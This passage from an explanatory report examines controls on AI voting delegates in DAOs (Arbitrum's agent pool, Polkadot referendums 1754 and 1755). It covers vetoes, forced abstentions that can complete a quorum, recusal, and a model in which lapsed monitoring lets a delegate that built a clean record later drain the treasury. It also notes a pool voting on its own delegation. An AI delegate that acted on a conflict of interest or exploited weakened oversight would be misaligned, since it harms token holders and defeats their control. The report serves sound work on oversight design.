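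An auditor could also check whether the pool kept an earlier promise. In the thread *Agentic Governance Initiative [AGI]*, a delegate complained that the pool had affected an election for grant managers, and welcomed its decision to stay out of future ones. Yet the pool held an internal vote on the AGV council election that ended in December 2025. Auditors could check Arbitrum's own Snapshot space to see whether the pool also voted there.

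Event Horizon meanwhile put more effort into tools that advise people. On 5 June, the day the Snapshot vote closed, it held the first call of a working group on AI tools. Participants suggested models that imitate leading delegates and an agent that tracks whether funded projects deliver, according to Event Horizon's *Agentic Governance Initiative [AGI] Working Group*. They also agreed that bots should stay out of forum discussions.

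In 2026, no DAO seems to have renewed or expanded an AI delegate's voting power based on an audit. Cybergov's delegation ended that January for reasons unrelated to its votes.

### Comparing the controls

| Control | Version tried or proposed | What an audit must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Small delegation | 100,000 ARB for the pool | The margins of past votes |
| Several competing agents | x23.ai's suggestion for Arbitrum | A common test, and each agent's underlying model |
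| Fixed term | One year for the pool | Enough checked votes before the term ends |
| Veto | Three of five committee members | Warning signs within hours |
| Forced abstention | Event Horizon's offer for close votes | The tally at the time, and a definition of "close" |
| Recusal | Polkadot referendum 1754 | Who funds and operates the agent |

L2BEAT chose a limit of 100,000 ARB because it expected that amount never to decide a vote. An auditor can test such a limit by counting how many past votes had a smaller margin. In Ines's DAO, the loan passed by 10,000 votes, so a limit of 100,000 would have been far too high.

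A small delegation loses little information, because an agent's choice shows its judgement as well with 100,000 ARB as with seven million. Some delegates worried that users would lose interest if the pool became too weak, but its later figures suggest otherwise. Turnout rose by more than three quarters, from 218 votes in June to 385 in December, even though each vote represented about 32,000 ARB in June and would represent about 260 in December if 100,000 ARB were shared equally. Users may not have cared about the power, or their agents may have just kept voting.

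A representative of x23.ai, the summary service that has since closed, wanted Arbitrum to divide voting power among several AI providers and compare their performance. Replying to Event Horizon's *Agentic Governance Initiative [AGI]*, he cited an Optimism programme that had selected several teams, including his own, to develop AI delegates. When another participant asked how he would define good performance, he named participation, contribution and alignment with Arbitrum's mission. An agent can participate and contribute in large volumes, so the comparison would depend almost entirely on alignment, which is the hardest of the three to measure. The comparison would also be misleading if the competing agents ran on the same model.

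Fixed terms work only if the evidence is ready before they end. At its July 2026 pace, Arbitrum would hold about 60 votes in a year, fewer than the 73 spot checks needed to estimate one agent's fidelity to within five points. A DAO could extend the term, accept a rougher estimate, or combine results from many principals. It should also set targets at the start. One delegate who voted for the cut complained that Arbitrum had never set clear objectives for the pool, which made it hard to judge success.

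### Vetoes and forced abstentions

After the Sybil incident, Event Horizon extended the veto period to 22 hours after the pool's internal vote closed. It also promised to alert the MSS to close results and surges of late votes. These signals can reveal fake accounts, but they wouldn't reveal a shared mistake, such as 150 honest agents misreading the same budget. Somebody would have to read the proposal and the agents' reasons before the deadline to catch that.

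A veto also needs people available to use it. Around the time of the June vote, the DAO was considering closing the MSS and moving its payment work to the Arbitrum Foundation. Areta, another delegate, supported the closure partly because it would save money. If a DAO closes the group that holds a veto, it has to give that power to someone else.

Event Horizon also offered to make the pool abstain whenever a vote was contentious and the pool was likely to decide it. It claimed that the pool would pose "effectively zero risk" with this rule and the veto. But in the AGV vote, abstentions counted towards the quorum along with votes in favour, and under such a rule a forced abstention can decide the result.

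For example, a proposal might have 95 million votes for and 90 million against, with a quorum of 100 million that counts votes for and abstentions but not votes against. The pool's seven million votes against would defeat the proposal, so the rule makes the pool abstain. The abstention raises the quorum count to 102 million, and the proposal passes. If the pool had not voted at all, the proposal would have failed for lack of a quorum. A rule meant to keep an agent from deciding close votes should therefore require it not to vote, even to abstain, when its abstention would complete the quorum.

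The rule can also fail when there are several agents. If a proposal leads by five million votes and two pools of seven million each then vote against it, it loses by nine million. It would still lose by two million if only one pool voted, so neither pool decides the vote alone and neither has to abstain. An auditor should therefore test as a group any agents that share an operator or underlying model.

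### Recusal and referendum 1754

In September 2025, two weeks after Cybergov received its voting power from the Web3 Foundation, a company called Clawbird put forward rules for AI delegates on Polkadot. Referendum 1754, in Polkassembly's *AI Delegate Conflict of Interest Detection Protocol*, covered any delegate that used AI assistance. Such a delegate was to consider recusal, meaning that it would stay out of a vote, on proposals that:

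- affected the oversight of AI in governance;
- changed delegation practices at the source of its own voting power;
- affected its own funding or operational status;
- created or changed systems for detecting conflicts of interest.

Delegates would also have had to disclose every human and AI involved in a decision and how much each had contributed. Voters rejected the referendum.

They also rejected its companion, number 1755, in Polkassembly's *Governance Integrity Framework for Delegated Systems*. It would have required decision logs, regular audits for conflicts of interest, and a record of every human intervention in an AI delegate's votes.

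Le Nexus, a group that voted against 1754, objected to the bureaucracy and argued that Cybergov had already set good standards. The objection to bureaucracy has some force, because if a model drafts a decision and a person approves it after a minute's reading, any percentage assigned to each one's contribution is arbitrary. But Cybergov's public files address a different problem, since even a perfect set of hashes would not show that the agent was voting on its own funding.

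The text was also unclear about whether delegates had to recuse themselves. Recusal is mandatory in the summary, but in the rules themselves delegates are only asked to "consider" it. An auditor could not reliably tell whether a delegate that considered recusal and then voted had broken the rule.

Compulsory recusal could be abused as well. Someone who expected AI delegates to oppose a $2 million grant could add a minor clause about AI oversight to the proposal and force them all to recuse themselves. Splitting mixed proposals into separate votes would prevent this.

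Event Horizon's pool would have had a conflict of interest under these rules, because it voted on its own delegation in June 2025. Option B was better for Event Horizon than option C, even though the pool voted to lose 98.6% of its power, so an auditor should calculate the result with and without the pool's tokens.

### Who pays for oversight

Arbitrum paid for oversight of the pool, but the money passed through Event Horizon. The 2024 plan gave Event Horizon the whole grant, including 125,000 ARB to pass on to the oversight committee in monthly payments. One of the committee's five members came from Event Horizon, which also wrote the reports on its own results. None of this shows that anyone acted improperly, but a DAO could easily pay the committee directly and hire someone else to measure turnout.

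L2BEAT and other delegates were the main ones to question the change of mandate. One participant who voted for option C thought L2BEAT shouldn't have had to do it.

Individual token holders have little reason to pay for an audit themselves. Suppose an audit costs $10,000 and lowers the chance of losing $2 million by two percentage points. That reduction is worth $40,000 to the DAO. If the total supply is ten million tokens, Ines's share of the benefit from her 60,000 tokens is $240, so she would gain if the DAO bought the audit but lose money if she bought it alone.

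DAO treasuries are an obvious source of funding, but voters may refuse. Polkadot reports that the Web3 Foundation had supported Clarys.AI's rejected request, but that some delegates saw no reason to pay $130,000 when existing AI tools did similar work. Polkassembly, which hosted the debates on both recusal referendums, became a read-only archive after a request for continued funding failed.

An operator could pay for the audit instead, as companies pay their financial auditors. The DAO should then choose the auditor and set the fee in advance, so that the operator can't reward a favourable report.

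### Why monitoring may fade

Even a DAO that starts with careful oversight may relax it as a delegate builds a good record. In *Delegated Control, Agency Conflicts and Endogenous Governance Cycles in Token-Based Platforms*, Fabi, Laturnus and Rossello (2026) model this with token holders who can't tell whether a delegate is honest or malicious. After each vote, a malicious delegate may try to drain the treasury, and if nothing happens, holders become more confident that the delegate is honest.

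If a malicious delegate attacks with probability q after each vote, then after k votes without an attack

Odds of malice = initial odds × (1 − q)ᵏ

A clean voting record is strong evidence that a delegate is trustworthy only if a malicious delegate would probably have attacked by then. Suppose token holders think there is a 10% chance that a delegate is malicious, and expect a malicious delegate to attack in 20% of votes. After ten votes without an attack, their estimate falls to about 1.2%. If they expect a malicious delegate to attack in only 1% of votes, the same record lowers their estimate only to about 9.1%.

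Checking takes time, so holders do it only when they expect enough benefit. In the model, the benefit to one holder is

Benefit of checking = P × (1 − θ) × D

P is the chance that the holder's vote decides which delegate is in charge. θ is the chance that an uninformed holder would choose the better delegate anyway, and D is how much more the better delegate is worth to the holder than the other. With P at 1%, θ at 60% and D at $5,000, checking is worth $20. If checking takes $15 of Ines's time, she checks. If she concludes from a long clean record that the wrong choice would cost her only $2,000, checking is worth $8 and she stops.

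Fabi and colleagues find that this can produce a cycle. A new delegate works hard to earn trust, holders stop checking, and a malicious delegate can then attack. After the damage, holders choose a new delegate and start checking again. A malicious delegate may even work harder than an honest one at first, because a good reputation and a larger treasury make the later attack more profitable.

Evidence from real attacks supports only part of this account. In a sample of 31 platforms, Fabi and colleagues found 15 attempts to take treasury money through governance, ten of which succeeded. Their introduction attributes the attempts to delegates, but their detailed description refers to outsiders with no previous connection to the platform. The cases suggest that inattention is dangerous, because the successful attacks mostly happened where few people were watching, but they cannot show that trusted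 delegates become malicious.

The attackers first passed proposals that changed control rights or lowered approval thresholds, and only then tried to take the money. An auditor who checks only an agent's votes on large payments would miss the step that made the theft possible.

AI could speed up the cycle because it lets a dishonest operator easily build up a record of activity. Fabi and colleagues recommend giving less weight to this activity and more to independent audits and later results. They also recommend paying delegates mainly in locked tokens that they can lose for misconduct.

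The deposit needed to deter an attack depends heavily on how often somebody checks. If an operator could gain G from a bad vote and an auditor would catch and stop it with probability d, the operator expects no profit when the deposit is at least

G × (1 − d) / d

For a gain of $50,000, a 20% chance of detection requires a deposit of $200,000. If the DAO reduces its checks after years of good behaviour until the chance of detection is 2%, the deposit has to rise to $2.45 million. Few operators could afford that, so it would be more practical to set a minimum number of random checks in the mandate and keep it however good the delegate's record becomes.
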